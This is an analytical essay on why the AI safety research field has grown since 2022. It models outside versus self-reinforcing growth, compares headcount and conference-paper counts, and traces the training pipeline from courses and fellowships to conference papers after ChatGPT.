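# Outside causes of AI safety's growth since 2022, and how to tell them from self-reinforcing growth

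## What does it mean for a research field to grow by itself or be pushed from outside?

AI safety is the field of research and policy work that aims to keep advanced AI systems from causing serious harm. Some people in it test models for dangerous abilities or study what happens inside them, while others draft standards and advise governments. The field is small. *AI safety field growth analysis 2025* (2025) estimated that it had about 400 full-time equivalents (FTE) in 2022 and 1,100 in 2025, counting two half-time people as one. Olson (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, suggested that everyone focused on making AI safe might fit on one transatlantic flight. Counts vary because people define the field differently.

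AI safety has grown quickly, and the possible causes fall into two groups. An outside cause (economists say "exogenous") is one that would have acted whatever the field's size, such as a product launch or a new government budget. Growth is self-reinforcing when people already in the field cause others to join. They teach courses, supervise students and found organizations that hire, so a larger field adds members faster. The distinction matters because donors and would-be researchers treat a field's growth as evidence of how much one more person would achieve, and the strength of that evidence depends on what caused the growth.

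### Neglectedness and the returns curve

Much of the vocabulary for this subject comes from effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited resources. *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact*, a standard statement from the career-advice organization 80,000 Hours, breaks the value of an extra person or dollar into scale (how good it would be to solve the problem), solvability (what fraction of the problem a doubling of effort would solve) and neglectedness (how few resources the problem already receives). Neglectedness matters because people tend to take the best opportunities first, leaving worse ones for latecomers. On the framework's scoring table, a problem with 1,000 full-time staff scores as ten times less promising than one with 100, other things equal.

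That factor of ten rests on a particular returns curve, meaning a curve of total output against total resources. Owen Cotton-Barratt gave the theoretical argument for it in an essay for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. He treats a field as a collection of separate problems, each with a benefit and a difficulty. He assumes that the difficulties are spread fairly evenly over several orders of magnitude, so that about as many problems need 10 to 100 person-years as need 100 to 1,000. He also assumes that harder problems are on average no more valuable than easy ones, and that no single discovery is worth far more than the rest. If researchers start with the easiest problems, each band of difficulty then yields about the same total benefit as the band before it but takes ten times as much work. Total benefit therefore rises by a fixed amount with every doubling of resources, and can be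 written as k log R, where R is the total resources invested and k is a constant. The slope is k/R, so the next unit of work is worth half as much once total resources have doubled.

Real researchers do not know in advance which problems are easy, so Cotton-Barratt checked two extremes. In one, researchers know everything and pick the problems with the best ratio of benefit to cost. In the other, they know nothing and work on every problem at once. Both gave roughly logarithmic returns. In a spreadsheet version with 100 equally valuable problems, each 5% harder than the last, the logarithmic rule implies that the marginal return after 1,000 units of effort is a fifth of what it was after 200. Working on every problem at once gave about a quarter. A companion essay, *The law of logarithmic returns* (Cotton-Barratt, 2015), cites supporting data on drug approvals, experience curves and the history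 of research progress.

The assumption that discoveries are of similar size may fail for AI safety, where one method could matter more than everything else together. *How to treat problems of unknown difficulty*, an earlier essay in the series, covers a single problem that is solved completely once effort reaches an unknown threshold. Cotton-Barratt argued that expected benefit should often rise logarithmically there too, though the actual benefit would come all at once. The logarithmic approximation can also break down near a field's beginning or end, which is a bigger problem for applying it to a young field.

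Returns may increase at first, as Ben Todd argued for organizations in 80,000 Hours' *Stop assuming ‘declining returns’ in small charities*. A lone founder has to do everything, whereas a larger staff can specialize. Fixed costs such as legal registration are spread over more work as an organization grows. Social proof also helps, since an idea with 1,000 supporters seems less strange than one with ten. These effects dominate at first, but later the organization saturates its market and becomes more bureaucratic. A graph of total output against resources is therefore S-shaped, getting steeper while returns increase and flattening as they diminish.

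People disagree about whether whole fields behave this way, even within 80,000 Hours. In its framework, problem areas normally have diminishing returns, and increasing returns occur only at very small scales, if at all. In the forum post *A cause can be too neglected*, saulius (2020) argued for the other side, saying that a new area is hard to work in because no one has built up the knowledge yet, new staff have no mentors, and funders have never heard of the problem. The discussion under that post includes a podcast remark by the philosopher Will MacAskill, who used AI as the example. He said that people who had only just noticed that AI mattered would not know what to do about it, so they would first have to find out where they could contribute, and returns would rise as they learned. But he also said, by April 2020, that the community had already built the infrastructure for working on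 AI. His remark therefore gives little support to placing AI safety at the foot of the S after 2022.

A later essay by Donny Feng goes further and argues that returns follow an S-curve in most real situations, with lag, growth and maturity phases. Feng's examples, solar power and alternative proteins, are weak evidence about research because they are industries where costs fall as factories scale up.

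The two views are compatible if an S-curve flattens into something like a logarithm. They don't establish where the curve bends or whether AI safety has passed that point.

### Three things that growth figures blur

A chart of rising headcount shows that a field has grown, but not why. The growth is self-reinforcing if earlier members brought in later ones. The chart also can't show whether the field has increasing returns to scale, because it doesn't measure output. A field has increasing returns if its useful output rises by a larger percentage than the people and money going into it.

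A field can be self-reinforcing and still have diminishing returns. Suppose recruitment by its members makes the field's total accumulated work grow at a continuous rate of 25% a year, which doubles it about every 2.8 years. Under logarithmic returns, each doubling adds the same benefit, so the field progresses at a steady pace while its payroll grows exponentially. Cotton-Barratt (2015), in *How valuable is movement growth?*, modeled a movement whose members spread awareness of it and so help it grow. In a 2017 foreword, he added that larger movements spend more on communication and coordination, a factor the original had left out. Together with diminishing returns, this means that doubling a movement's size might yield much less than twice the value.

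The reverse combination is also possible. A ministry might set the number of posts at a closed government laboratory and double the staff from 100 to 200. If output triples because the newcomers can specialize and share equipment, the laboratory has increasing returns, even though nobody joined because of the people already there. If the ministry then freezes hiring, the staff stays at 200 however productive the laboratory has become.

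Todd's main example, Giving What We Can, shows why people confuse the two ideas. The group asks people to pledge part of their income to charity, and its main product is new members, so higher returns to staff and faster recruitment are nearly the same thing. The product of a research field is solved problems, and recruits are at best a means to solving them.

"Critical mass" is ambiguous in the same way. It can refer to returns, meaning the size at which a field has finished its set-up work and each newcomer adds a lot. It can also refer to recruitment, meaning the size above which a field keeps growing after outside help stops. A field may reach either size without reaching the other.

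### Two fields with the same growth curve

A simple equation keeps the two causes of growth apart:

dN/dt = a(t) + bN

Here N is headcount and t is time in years. The outside push, a(t), is the number of people per year that outside drivers bring in at time t. The constant b is the self-reinforcing rate, the number of further people each member brings in per year. Departures are subtracted from b, so b can be negative.

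Two hypothetical fields, A and B, each start with 300 people. Field A has b = 0.25 a year and no outside push, so its headcount after t years is 300e^(0.25t). In field B, members recruit nobody (b = 0), and all the growth comes from an outside push of 75e^(0.25t) people a year. After t years, that push has added 300e^(0.25t) − 300 people, which brings the total, including the original 300, to 300e^(0.25t). The two fields therefore have the same headcount at all times, and both reach about 635 people after three years.

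If any outside push stops at year three, Field A, which never had one, still grows to about 1,344 people by year six, while Field B stays at 635. The table also shows two intermediate or harsher cases that follow the same curve for the first three years.

| Field | b, per year | Outside push, people per year | Year 3 | Year 6 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A: all self-reinforcing | 0.25 | none | 635 | 1,344 |
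| Half and half | 0.125 | 37.5e^(0.25t) | 635 | 924 |
| B: all outside push | 0 | 75e^(0.25t) | 635 | 635 |
| B, with a tenth leaving each year | −0.10 | 105e^(0.25t) | 635 | 470 |

The last row is probably more realistic than plain B, since people leave research fields. A stronger push can, while it lasts, hide those departures.

The equation simplifies a lot. If b is constant, there is no critical mass, because a field without a push grows at any size when b is positive and shrinks at any size when b is negative. For there to be a threshold, b has to rise with headcount. Suppose b is −0.1 below 500 people and 0.1 above. If a push carries the field to 635 people and then stops, the field keeps growing and reaches about 857 three years later. If the push stops at 450, the field shrinks. A temporary push can therefore have a permanent effect. The two terms can also mix in practice. A donor's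 money comes from outside the field, but it raises b if it pays for members to teach newcomers.

### Which decisions depend on the cause

The kind of growth most directly affects the value of the next researcher. If one extra person joins field A at the start, the field has about 4.5 more people by year six, counting that person and everyone they bring in directly or indirectly, and it gains about 14 person-years of work. An extra person in field B doesn't bring in anyone else, so the field gains only that person's six person-years.

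Cotton-Barratt's article on movement growth shows how large this multiplier can get. It considers a movement of 10,000 people that gains ten a day and will level off at 100,000. Ten extra recruits bring all later growth forward by a day, which adds a day's work from each of the 90,000 people still to come, or about 25 years of work per recruit. If the movement will level off at 20,000, each recruit adds less than three years. Both figures assume that new members bring forward everyone who comes after them. In a field like B, the next cohort arrives when the next model launches or the next budget passes, so a recruit adds only their own work.

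Those sums are in years of labor. To convert them into value, we need to know how returns change as the field grows and becomes less neglected. If returns are logarithmic and headcount stands in for total resources, growth from 400 to 1,100 people cut the value of the next researcher to about 36% of what it was. If the field was still on the steepening part of an S-shaped returns curve, the same growth raised that value.

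Neglectedness also depends on future resources, and 80,000 Hours suggests considering where resources are heading as well as their present level. A donor who sees 635 people in field B and extrapolates to 1,344 in year six will expect the problem to be far less neglected by then than it turns out to be. There is also no agreed level at which a problem stops being neglected. *What would it look like for AIS to no longer be neglected?* (Rockwell, 2023) asked for a benchmark, and one commenter proposed spending on the scale of climate policy, in the hundreds of billions of dollars. Another compared AI with biological risks, which they roughly estimated received $1 billion a year. If work on AI were ten times as important and tractable, the two problems would be equally neglected, relative to their promise, once AI safety received $10 billion a year.

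Persistence is growth or activity that continues after the outside driver that started it has gone. It matters to a student choosing a five-year doctorate, who has to guess whether there will be jobs at the end of it, and to a university deciding whether to create permanent posts, which faces a similar guess. Past growth is a fair guide for a while in field A, but in field B they have to forecast the driver.

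Public attention alone may not count as a push. In the same discussion, the researcher Carl Shulman observed that AI safety had always had far more media coverage than people working on it. He compared it with pandemic prevention, where even Covid-19 had not led Congress to pass a bill he considered pretty good.

### Why a funder should care about the cause

A funder might reply that none of this history matters. What counts for a grant is the present slope of the returns curve, the extra benefit from the next dollar or researcher, and that slope is the same whether a chatbot or a friend persuaded the existing researchers to join. For a small grant that pays for research and affects nobody else's choices, this is correct. (A grant that pays for recruitment is different, since its value depends on b as well.)

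Nobody can observe the slope, because there is no agreed unit for how much safer a piece of research has made the world. People therefore look for indirect signs, such as the rapid growth in headcount and papers. That growth is evidence that the field has reached the steep part of its curve, and so deserves more money, only if it is more likely under increasing returns than under diminishing returns. If people joined because they saw the field's research starting to succeed, the growth is some evidence of a steep slope. But if they joined because ChatGPT had alarmed them, they would have done so under either kind of returns, and the growth is not evidence about the slope.

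Confounders can cause a similar mistake in interpreting figures for output per researcher. A confounder is a third factor that affects both the supposed cause and the supposed effect. For example, more capable AI models can attract people to safety work and also give each researcher better tools and more to study. Headcount and output per head would then rise together, as they would under increasing returns, even if the field's size had contributed nothing. So although the cause of growth is not a separate term in the funder's calculation, the funder needs to know it to judge how far to trust growth data as evidence for the slope.

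It also matters which diminishing returns curve the funder is looking at. Oesterheld (2020) warned that the easily measured versions of neglectedness are hard to translate into the version that matters for returns. Shulman's comments in 2023 give a concrete reason. Another commenter had asked whether the rest of the world's effect on AI risk could be rounded to zero, given how many more people were becoming aware of the problem. Shulman replied that people focused on the problem attended to whole categories of activity that the wider world was not trying, and that this work "has its own diminishing returns curve."

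If he is right, total headcount can mislead even when the count is accurate. Suppose 1,050 of a field's 1,100 people do work that companies would pay for anyway, and 50 do work that nobody else attempts. An outside push then doubles the larger group without changing the smaller one. If returns are logarithmic and headcount again stands in for resources, the next researcher to join the larger group adds half as much value as before, while the next to join the smaller group adds as much as before. A funder who looked only at the field's total would conclude that the value of each had fallen by almost half.

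## How fast has AI safety grown, and how much of the curve comes from the counting?

Estimates of AI safety's annual growth range from under 20%, based on headcounts, to more than 100%, based on counts of conference papers. Some of this spread is real, since the numbers of people and papers can grow at different rates, but much of it comes from choices about what to count. Those choices can also shift growth from one year to another, which matters when trying to match it to a cause.

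### Headcounts in 2022 and 2025

The main headcounts come from two posts by Stephen McAleese. For *Estimating the Current and Future Number of AI Safety Researchers* (2022), he listed organizations working to reduce existential risk from AI and estimated how many full-time researchers each had, using staff pages, publication records, LinkedIn and answers from employees. He got 277 technical and 86 non-technical researchers, which he rounded to 300 and 100. *AI safety field growth analysis 2025* repeated the estimate with a longer list and found 604 full-time equivalents in technical work and about 500 in policy, governance and advocacy.

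The 2022 figures were very uncertain. McAleese's range for technical researchers was 99 to 558, so growth to 604 could have been anywhere from 8% to sixfold. He got the range by adding up the lowest and highest guesses for every organization, which probably exaggerates the uncertainty. The figure of about 580 people for early 2024 is a projection, not a third count. In a reply to a 2024 forum question about the field's size, McAleese took his 2022 total of 400 and applied growth of 28% a year for a year and a half.

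The rounded totals imply that technical work grew by 26% a year between the two posts, and non-technical work by 71%. Without rounding, the rates are 30% and 78%. McAleese also fitted curves to his 2025 data for the years since 2010, which gave lower rates of 21% a year for technical headcount and about 30% for non-technical headcount. The non-technical rate can only be a rough average because it comes from a straight-line fit. A straight line adds the same number of people every year, so its percentage growth keeps falling.

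The fitted rates cover a longer period, but a bigger problem is that the two posts counted different things. Of the 604 technical staff in the 2025 total, 143 worked at organizations that were missing from McAleese's earlier list, even though the founding dates in his table show that they already existed in 2022. One example is MATS, a program that trains new safety researchers. The 2022 total also included 80 "other" people, mostly independent researchers and students who posted on the Alignment Forum, a website for technical safety work. This partly made up for the missing organizations, but the 2025 total has no such category.

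The organizations on the 2022 list grew only slightly as a group, from 197 technical researchers in 2022 to 223 in 2025, counting those that had closed as zero. Almost all the growth in the technical count therefore comes from organizations that opened after 2022 or that McAleese had not listed before. Within the 2022 group, Anthropic's safety staff went from 15 to 40 on these estimates, while the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley went from 25 to 10. That fall is probably an error, because a member of the center commented that it had about 18 full-time-equivalent technical staff.

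The same commenter objected more broadly that the post counts people at AI safety organizations, while many people do safety research elsewhere, especially in universities. McAleese accepted this objection. The commenter also said that the list omitted many Chinese groups. Other errors inflate the count. The non-technical list includes 25 FTE for Cambridge's Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, but someone who works there guessed that only about a quarter of its work was relevant to the risks of very advanced AI. If the undercount stayed proportionally the same, it would not affect the growth rate. But McAleese suspected in 2024 that academic safety work was growing faster than the new organizations, in which case the headcounts understate growth.

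### What happens between the two counts

McAleese had real estimates for only two years, so he filled in the others by making assumptions about each organization's history. In 2022, he assumed that each one had grown in a straight line from zero at its founding to its current size, and an exponential fit gave growth of 28% a year. In 2025, he gave each organization its current headcount for every year since its founding. The 2025 curve therefore rises only when an organization opens, not when an existing one hires, and falls only when one closes.

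This puts a lot of growth in the wrong years. The curve shows all 40 of Anthropic's safety staff in 2021, when the company opened, although McAleese's own count for 2022 was only 15. Apart Research had four people in the 2022 count and 30 in the 2025 count, but the curve shows 30 from 2022 onwards. Anyone using the curve to test whether ChatGPT's release in November 2022 sped up hiring would count some later hires as having come before the release.

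Backdating also raises the early part of the curve, which makes growth look slower. The 2025 table implies 108 technical staff in 2016, while the organizations in the 2022 post had only about 25 in total that year under the straight-line assumption. Part of the difference comes from organizations McAleese added later. If each new count adds groups that had existed for years, the latest one probably omits some too.

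The table below compares growth between the two counts with growth within the 2025 dataset. That dataset's figure for 2022 is the total 2025 headcount of organizations open in 2022.

| Type of work | 2022, as counted then | 2022, in the 2025 data | 2025 | Yearly growth between the counts | Yearly growth within the 2025 data |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Technical | 277 | 386 | 604 | 30% | 16% |
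| Non-technical | 86 | 294 | 489 | 78% | 18% |
| Total | 363 | 680 | 1,093 | 44% | 17% |

The higher rates probably overstate growth because the later list was longer, and the lower rates probably understate it because they leave out hiring at existing organizations. My best estimate is somewhere in between, which is a wide range. A field growing 17% a year doubles in about four and a half years, while one growing 44% a year doubles in less than two.

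One reader thought the 2025 point made the curve look S-shaped, as if growth were levelling off. McAleese replied that he had collected the data in September, before all of the year's new organizations had appeared. Backdating would also tend to flatten the end of the curve, even if the field were growing steadily, because it counts later hires in the year their organization opened, and newer organizations have had less time to hire. The technical organizations that opened in 2021 now average 12 people, while those that opened in 2024 average about six, probably in part for this reason.

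### Counts of papers

Paper counts avoid backdating, since every paper has a date, but someone still has to decide which papers are about safety. Two recent counts use narrow definitions. *How much of ML research is about AI safety?*, a 2026 post and website, covers all 55,794 papers accepted by three leading machine learning conferences (ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS) from 2019 to 2026. A language model sorted each paper into one of four classes based on its title and abstract. Safety papers rose from nine in 2019, or 0.3% of that year's papers, to 999 in 2026, or 8.3%. The 2026 count already exceeds 2025's 744, even without NeurIPS, which had not yet taken place.

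Silva and Oduro (2026), in *Whose Safety?*, did something similar for 69,290 papers from ten conferences on machine learning, language processing and AI ethics. A first pass screened every paper, and a second reread the candidates and dropped those where safety was a minor topic. That left 34 safety papers in 2020 (0.5% of that year's papers), 160 in 2023 (1.5%), 580 in 2024 (4.0%) and 1,282 in 2025 (6.4%). Silva and Oduro repeated the screening on a sample with a model from a different developer. The two models agreed on 98% of papers in the first pass but on only 85% of candidates in the second, so the exact totals are less certain than the trend. The agreement between the two projects is not independent confirmation, because both used DeepSeek models, titles and abstracts, and nearly the same four classes.

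Broader definitions give slower growth. In *Brainrot*, Chalkidis and Søgaard (2026) searched machine learning and language conferences for words related to topics such as harm, risk, attacks, toxicity, fairness and misinformation. They found about 600 papers in 2022 (9%) and over 2,000 in 2025 (12%). They did not check the matches by hand, and said they cared more about the general trend than the precise numbers.

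The Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), a project at Georgetown University, defines safety research even more broadly, as work to ensure that AI systems do what their makers intend, with minimal side effects, in real-world conditions. This includes research on robustness to noisy data, explainability and unwanted bias. ETO trained a classifier to imitate its staff's judgments about which articles qualify. Its *Still a drop in the bucket* reported about 45,000 safety articles from 2018 to 2023 and growth of 312% over that period, but safety was only about 2% of AI research. The share is low despite the broad definition because ETO compares safety articles with all English-language AI articles, most of which never appear at the leading conferences.

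| Count | Definition | Period | Growth in safety papers | Average yearly growth | Safety share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Silva and Oduro | Narrow | 2020–2025 | 38-fold | 107% | 0.5% to 6.4% |
| *How much of ML research is about AI safety?* | Narrow | 2019–2026 (2026 incomplete) | 111-fold | 96% | 0.3% to 8.3% |
| Chalkidis and Søgaard | Broad | 2022–2025 | Over 3-fold | About 50% | 9% to 12% |
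| ETO | Very broad | 2018–2023 | 4-fold | 33% | About 2% overall |

The gap between the narrow and broad counts remains when the years match. From 2022 to 2025, safety papers at the three machine learning conferences grew more than 15-fold under the narrow definition, from 48 to 744, while Chalkidis and Søgaard's broad count grew a little over threefold. ETO's count covers a different period, which ends just before the steepest growth in the narrow counts.

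### Why narrow definitions give faster growth

Different definitions of AI safety produce different labels for individual papers as well as different totals. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) used keywords and a language model to find 6,442 safety and ethics papers at 12 conferences. Silva and Oduro matched many of these to their own data. Of the 1,882 matched papers that Roytburg and Miller had labeled safety, only 27% counted as safety under the narrower definition. Another 31% fell under reliability and explainability, 32% under general machine learning and the rest under ethics.

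The papers that a narrow definition excludes are often on older subjects. *AI Safety for Everyone* (Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh, 2025) reviewed 383 papers under a very broad definition and found that the largest group dealt with noise and outliers in data. Yearly publications in its sample had been rising since 2016. A broad count therefore starts with a large stock of established work, while a narrow one starts near zero, so adding a few hundred papers multiplies a starting count of 34 far more than one of 600.

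Narrow definitions also depend on which technology researchers use. Silva and Oduro class work on adversarial robustness (resistance to inputs designed to make a model fail) as safety if it concerns large language models, but as reliability if it concerns specialized image-recognition models. A researcher who attacked image classifiers in 2020 and chatbots in 2025 would enter the safety count without changing specialty. This could matter a lot, because research on attacking, defending, constraining and testing models rose from 18% of the safety papers they counted in 2020 (about six papers) to 60% in 2025 (about 770), which is roughly three-fifths of all the growth in their count. Some of the researchers who wrote these papers are surely new to the subject, and attacks on a chatbot with millions of users may well matter more for safety than attacks on an image classifier. Tracing the researchers'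 earlier papers would show how many had switched from similar work.

Changes in where groups publish can have a similar effect. *How much of ML research is about AI safety?* notes that much safety work appears in workshops, preprints, reports and blog posts, which it does not count. If a group that used to publish on forums starts sending the same work to NeurIPS, the conference count rises even though the group is doing no more research.

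The way people search for papers can also make a field seem to grow faster than it did. The post *I had Claude read every AI safety paper since 2020* began with about 350 known papers and collected about 8,000 others that cited at least three of them. An AI model then picked out the ones about safety, which brought the database to nearly 4,000 papers. A paper from 2020 can't cite work from 2023, so it had far fewer chances to qualify, and a graph of the database's papers by year would exaggerate the field's growth. The author acknowledges this bias towards recent papers.

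### How much of the growth is growth of the conferences

*The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research* (2026) counted 1,206 papers at five leading AI conferences in 2014 and 12,026 in 2024. A topic that kept a constant share of those papers would also have grown tenfold.

Silva and Oduro's figures make it possible to separate the two effects. The number of safety papers is the total number of papers multiplied by the safety share. From 2020 to 2025, the total rose from 6,946 to 20,160, or 2.9-fold, and the share rose 13-fold. Together they produce the 37.7-fold growth in safety papers:

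37.7 ≈ 2.9 × 13.0

Taking natural logarithms turns the multiplication into addition:

3.63 ≈ 1.07 + 2.56

On this scale, growth of the conferences accounts for about 29% (1.07/3.63) of the growth in safety papers, with the other 71% coming from the rising share of papers about safety.

With raw subtraction, the contribution of conference growth would depend on which change is counted first. If the safety share had stayed at its 2020 level, the larger conferences of 2025 would have had 99 safety papers, 65 more than in 2020, so conference growth would account for only 5% of the 1,248 extra papers. If the share had risen first, while the conferences stayed the same size, they would have had about 442 safety papers, and conference growth would have added the remaining 840, or 67% of the increase. The logarithmic split is the same in either order.

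The same calculation for the three machine learning conferences gives 36% over the same five years. Breaking the period up shows that the balance changed:

| Period | Growth in safety papers, Silva and Oduro | Part from conference growth | Growth in safety papers, three conferences | Part from conference growth |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2020–2023 | 4.7-fold | 28% | 3.9-fold | 43% |
| 2023–2024 | 3.6-fold | 23% | 3.7-fold | 23% |
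| 2024–2025 | 2.2-fold | 41% | 2.0-fold | 46% |
| 2020–2025 | 37.7-fold | 29% | 28.6-fold | 36% |

Safety's share of conference papers jumped most between 2023 and 2024. Since conferences publish papers some months after researchers write them, much of the work behind that jump probably dates from 2023. The number of safety papers still doubled the following year, but growth in the conferences themselves accounted for over two-fifths of the increase.

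These percentages depend on the small numbers at the start. If Silva and Oduro's classifier had missed half the safety papers of 2020, the true growth would be about 19-fold, and the part due to conference growth would rise from 29% to 36%. The definition of a safety paper matters more. In Chalkidis and Søgaard's broad count, the safety share rose only from 9% to 12%, so conference growth accounts for roughly three-quarters of the growth in safety papers.

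Conference growth is almost entirely an outside driver. Safety papers made up only 9% of the papers that Silva and Oduro's venues added, and without them the venues would still have grown 2.7-fold. The calculation removes only this driver, so the other 71% can't all be counted as self-reinforcing growth. Other outside drivers could also have raised safety's share.

### Has safety grown faster than capabilities research?

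Capabilities research aims to make AI systems more powerful. If it grows faster than safety research, safety's share of the total effort shrinks even while safety research grows.

Under the narrow definitions, safety papers at conferences have clearly grown faster than other papers. At the venues Silva and Oduro studied, safety papers grew by 107% a year from 2020 to 2025, while all other papers grew by about 22%. Those other papers are only a rough stand-in for capabilities research, since they include ethics, reliability and theory. *Topical Phase Transitions in Artificial Intelligence Research* (2026) found that growth at five major conferences accelerated from 2022. The total number of papers at ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS grew by about 35% a year between 2022 and 2025.

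The comparison is much less clear for headcount. One rough estimate of growth in capabilities research is 30% to 40% a year, based on the growth of AI companies and of machine learning papers. OpenAI, for instance, went from about 300 employees in 2021 to about 3,000 a few years later, though many of them don't do research. The estimate falls within the 17% to 44% range for safety headcount, so we can't tell from the available data which group grew faster.

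Estimates of the number of capabilities researchers depend on who is counted. *Estimating the Current and Future Number of AI Safety Researchers* cites Ben Todd's 2022 estimate that more than 100,000 people worked on AI capabilities, compared with about 100 on technical safety, up from about 30 in 2017. McAleese thought the capabilities figure was far too high because he would count only people who advance the state of the art. CSET, the Georgetown research center that runs ETO, counted job postings instead and found about 1.6 million in the US for AI development roles between 2010 and early 2026. The number of postings isn't the number of people employed, and many of these roles involve deploying existing systems, so the total is a poor measure of how many researchers are advancing the frontier.

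The paper and headcount figures for safety are also hard to reconcile. Between 2022 and 2025, the number of safety papers at the three machine learning conferences grew more than 15-fold, while McAleese's headcount grew about threefold. Higher output per person, perhaps with help from AI writing tools, could explain some of the difference. But most of the new papers come from researchers outside dedicated safety organizations, whom the headcount mostly leaves out.

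## How did ChatGPT, later models and public alarm bring people into the field?

An event like the release of ChatGPT can make AI safety grow in two ways. The news worries people, some of whom apply for courses and fellowships, and some of those go on to get safety jobs and write papers. A more capable model also gives existing researchers something new to study, because they can test for some behaviors only in a system able to show them. If most of the growth came from newcomers, applications should have risen well before papers did. If it came mostly from existing researchers, papers could have multiplied within a year or so without any rise in applications.

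### From the news to a conference paper

People who train to enter the field spend much of that time waiting. A common first step is an online course from BlueDot Impact, a British nonprofit, with eight weeks of reading and discussion and a four-week project. At the start of 2023, BlueDot launched a course only every four or five months, according to its *Who we are*.

The next step is often a fellowship, in which newcomers do a research project under an experienced mentor. For its autumn 2026 program, MATS took applications until June 7 and began on September 28. The previous deadline was January 18, so anyone who just missed it waited almost five months for the next. Pivotal, another fellowship, starts sooner after its deadline. The listing for BlueDot Impact's information session *Inside Pivotal* gave a deadline of November 30, 2025 and a start date of February 9. Both fellowships last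 nine or ten weeks, and MATS offers some fellows another six months.

A finished paper then has to wait for a conference. The three leading machine learning conferences take submissions in late September (ICLR), around the end of January (ICML) and in May (NeurIPS), and each meets six or seven months after its deadline.

| Step | Shortest, in months | Longest, in months |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Wait for a course to start | 0 | 5 |
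| Introductory course | 3 | 3 |
| Wait for a fellowship deadline, then for the start | 2 | 8 |
| Fellowship | 2 | 2 |
| Extension | 0 | 6 |
| Wait for a conference deadline | 0 | 4 |
| Review, then the conference | 6 | 7 |
| Total | 13 | 35 |

So a newcomer's first conference paper should appear roughly one to three years after the news that prompted it, or later for someone who starts a doctorate. The 13-month path requires finishing a paper during a ten-week fellowship, just before a deadline, which few people manage. In *MATS Summer 2023 Retrospective*, Rocket, Gil and colleagues report that 75% of that summer's scholars still considered their publication record an obstacle to a safety career when the program ended.

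An established machine learning researcher who switches to AI safety can skip the course and the fellowship. If the research takes three to six months, the paper appears 9 to 17 months after the switch.

### What the application figures measure

MATS has the most useful series of application counts. Rocket, Gil and colleagues reported 461 applicants for summer 2023, and *MATS Winter 2023-24 Retrospective*, by Rocket, Vaughan and colleagues, reported 429 for the following winter. MATS's *How has the applicant pool changed across cohorts?* gives completed applications for each later round. The summer 2022 figure below is an estimate based on 31 fellows and a 33% acceptance rate from *AI safety undervalues founders*, an essay by someone who helped build MATS.

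| MATS program | Applications | Notable events since the row above |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Summer 2022 | About 90 | |
| Summer 2023 | 461 | ChatGPT (November 2022), GPT-4 and an open letter calling for a pause in AI development (both March 2023) |
| Winter 2023–24 | 429 | Open letter on the risk of extinction (May 2023) |
| Summer 2024 | 1,184 | OpenAI's board dismisses its chief executive, who returns within days (November 2023) |
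| Winter 2024–25 | 878 | OpenAI's first reasoning model, o1 (September 2024) |
| Summer 2025 | 1,454 | DeepSeek's reasoning model, R1 (January 2025) |
| Winter 2025–26 | 1,296 | |
| Summer 2026 | 2,210 | |

ChatGPT's effect is hard to find in the MATS application numbers. Applications rose about fivefold between the first two rows, but summer 2022 was the first round open to everyone, and MATS advertised more widely in 2023. The winter 2023–24 round closed in November 2023, after GPT-4, both open letters and months of alarmed news coverage, yet it drew slightly fewer applicants than the round before. Winter rounds usually draw fewer, so the drop may hide a small rise. The big increase came in summer 2024, when the program received more than two and a half times as many applications as the previous summer.

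A delay could explain this. MATS told prospective applicants that its ideal candidate knew as much about AI safety as someone who had taken BlueDot's alignment course. People who became worried in spring 2023 and took a course that autumn would have been ready to apply in early 2024.

Some applicants may have wanted a career in AI more than a career in safety. In the discussion under *AI safety undervalues founders*, a critic complained that half of recent MATS participants couldn't explain why AI might be an existential risk, and argued that incentives favored people suited to highly paid machine learning jobs. The author disputed the first claim and replied that measures of technical ability had risen consistently. Both could be partly right if recent cohorts contain better engineers who care less about existential risk. In that case, the job market for engineers would explain some of the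 field's growth, and public alarm would explain less of it.

Repeat applicants also inflate the later figures. MATS's *Do returning applicants do better than first-timers?* reports that 569 of the summer 2026 applicants, about 26%, said they had applied before, which leaves roughly 1,640 first-timers. The number of first-timers rose by 13% over the year if nobody in the summer 2025 pool had applied before, or by 52% if the share of repeat applicants was the same in both years. The actual increase is probably in between, because a program that rejects more people each year has more past applicants who might try again.

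BlueDot Impact's enrollment figures mainly measure how many places it offered. It received 450 applications for its alignment course in early 2022 and made 342 offers. It trained 800 people in 2023, and planned to train about 3,000 in 2024 and 5,000 in 2025. It now puts the total since 2022 at more than 10,000. During 2023, BlueDot automated much of its administration, which let the same number of staff launch a course every month. That change alone made room for about four times as many courses a year. The later totals may also overstate the growth in training, since by 2025 BlueDot was offering a five-day course alongside its 12-week ones.

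Advertising explains some of the later growth, but little of the growth in 2023. At the beginning of that year, BlueDot Impact did no marketing and relied on word of mouth. It bought LinkedIn advertisements for its March 2024 course, but Jones (2024) found in *Getting good people retrospective (AI Alignment March 2024)* that they brought in few participants and none of the strong ones. BlueDot tried five platforms for the next course, and Jones's early analysis suggested that its LinkedIn spending had become at least ten times as effective.

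Jones also reported BlueDot's traffic from Google, a rare measure of search interest. It was stable for about 18 months before BlueDot improved its website in early 2024, a period that included GPT-4's release and both open letters. After the improvements, BlueDot's pages appeared in search results about 16 times as often and got nearly three times as many clicks. Jones cautioned that other things had changed too, including general interest in AI safety. Flat traffic in 2023 doesn't prove that interest was flat, because the old site may have ranked so low that people searching for a course never saw it. Still, if the alarm of 2023 sent many people looking for a way into the field, very few of them reached BlueDot, one of the main ways in, through Google.

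### Does the 2023–2024 jump in papers fit?

The number of safety papers at leading conferences more than tripled between 2023 and 2024, and submission deadlines help explain why. Papers for ICLR 2023 were due two months before ChatGPT came out. Those for ICML 2023 were due less than two months after its release, and those for NeurIPS 2023 were due two months after GPT-4's release. The deadlines for the same three conferences in 2024 fell about 10, 14 and 18 months after ChatGPT's release. So 2024 was the first year in which every paper at these conferences could have been a response to ChatGPT.

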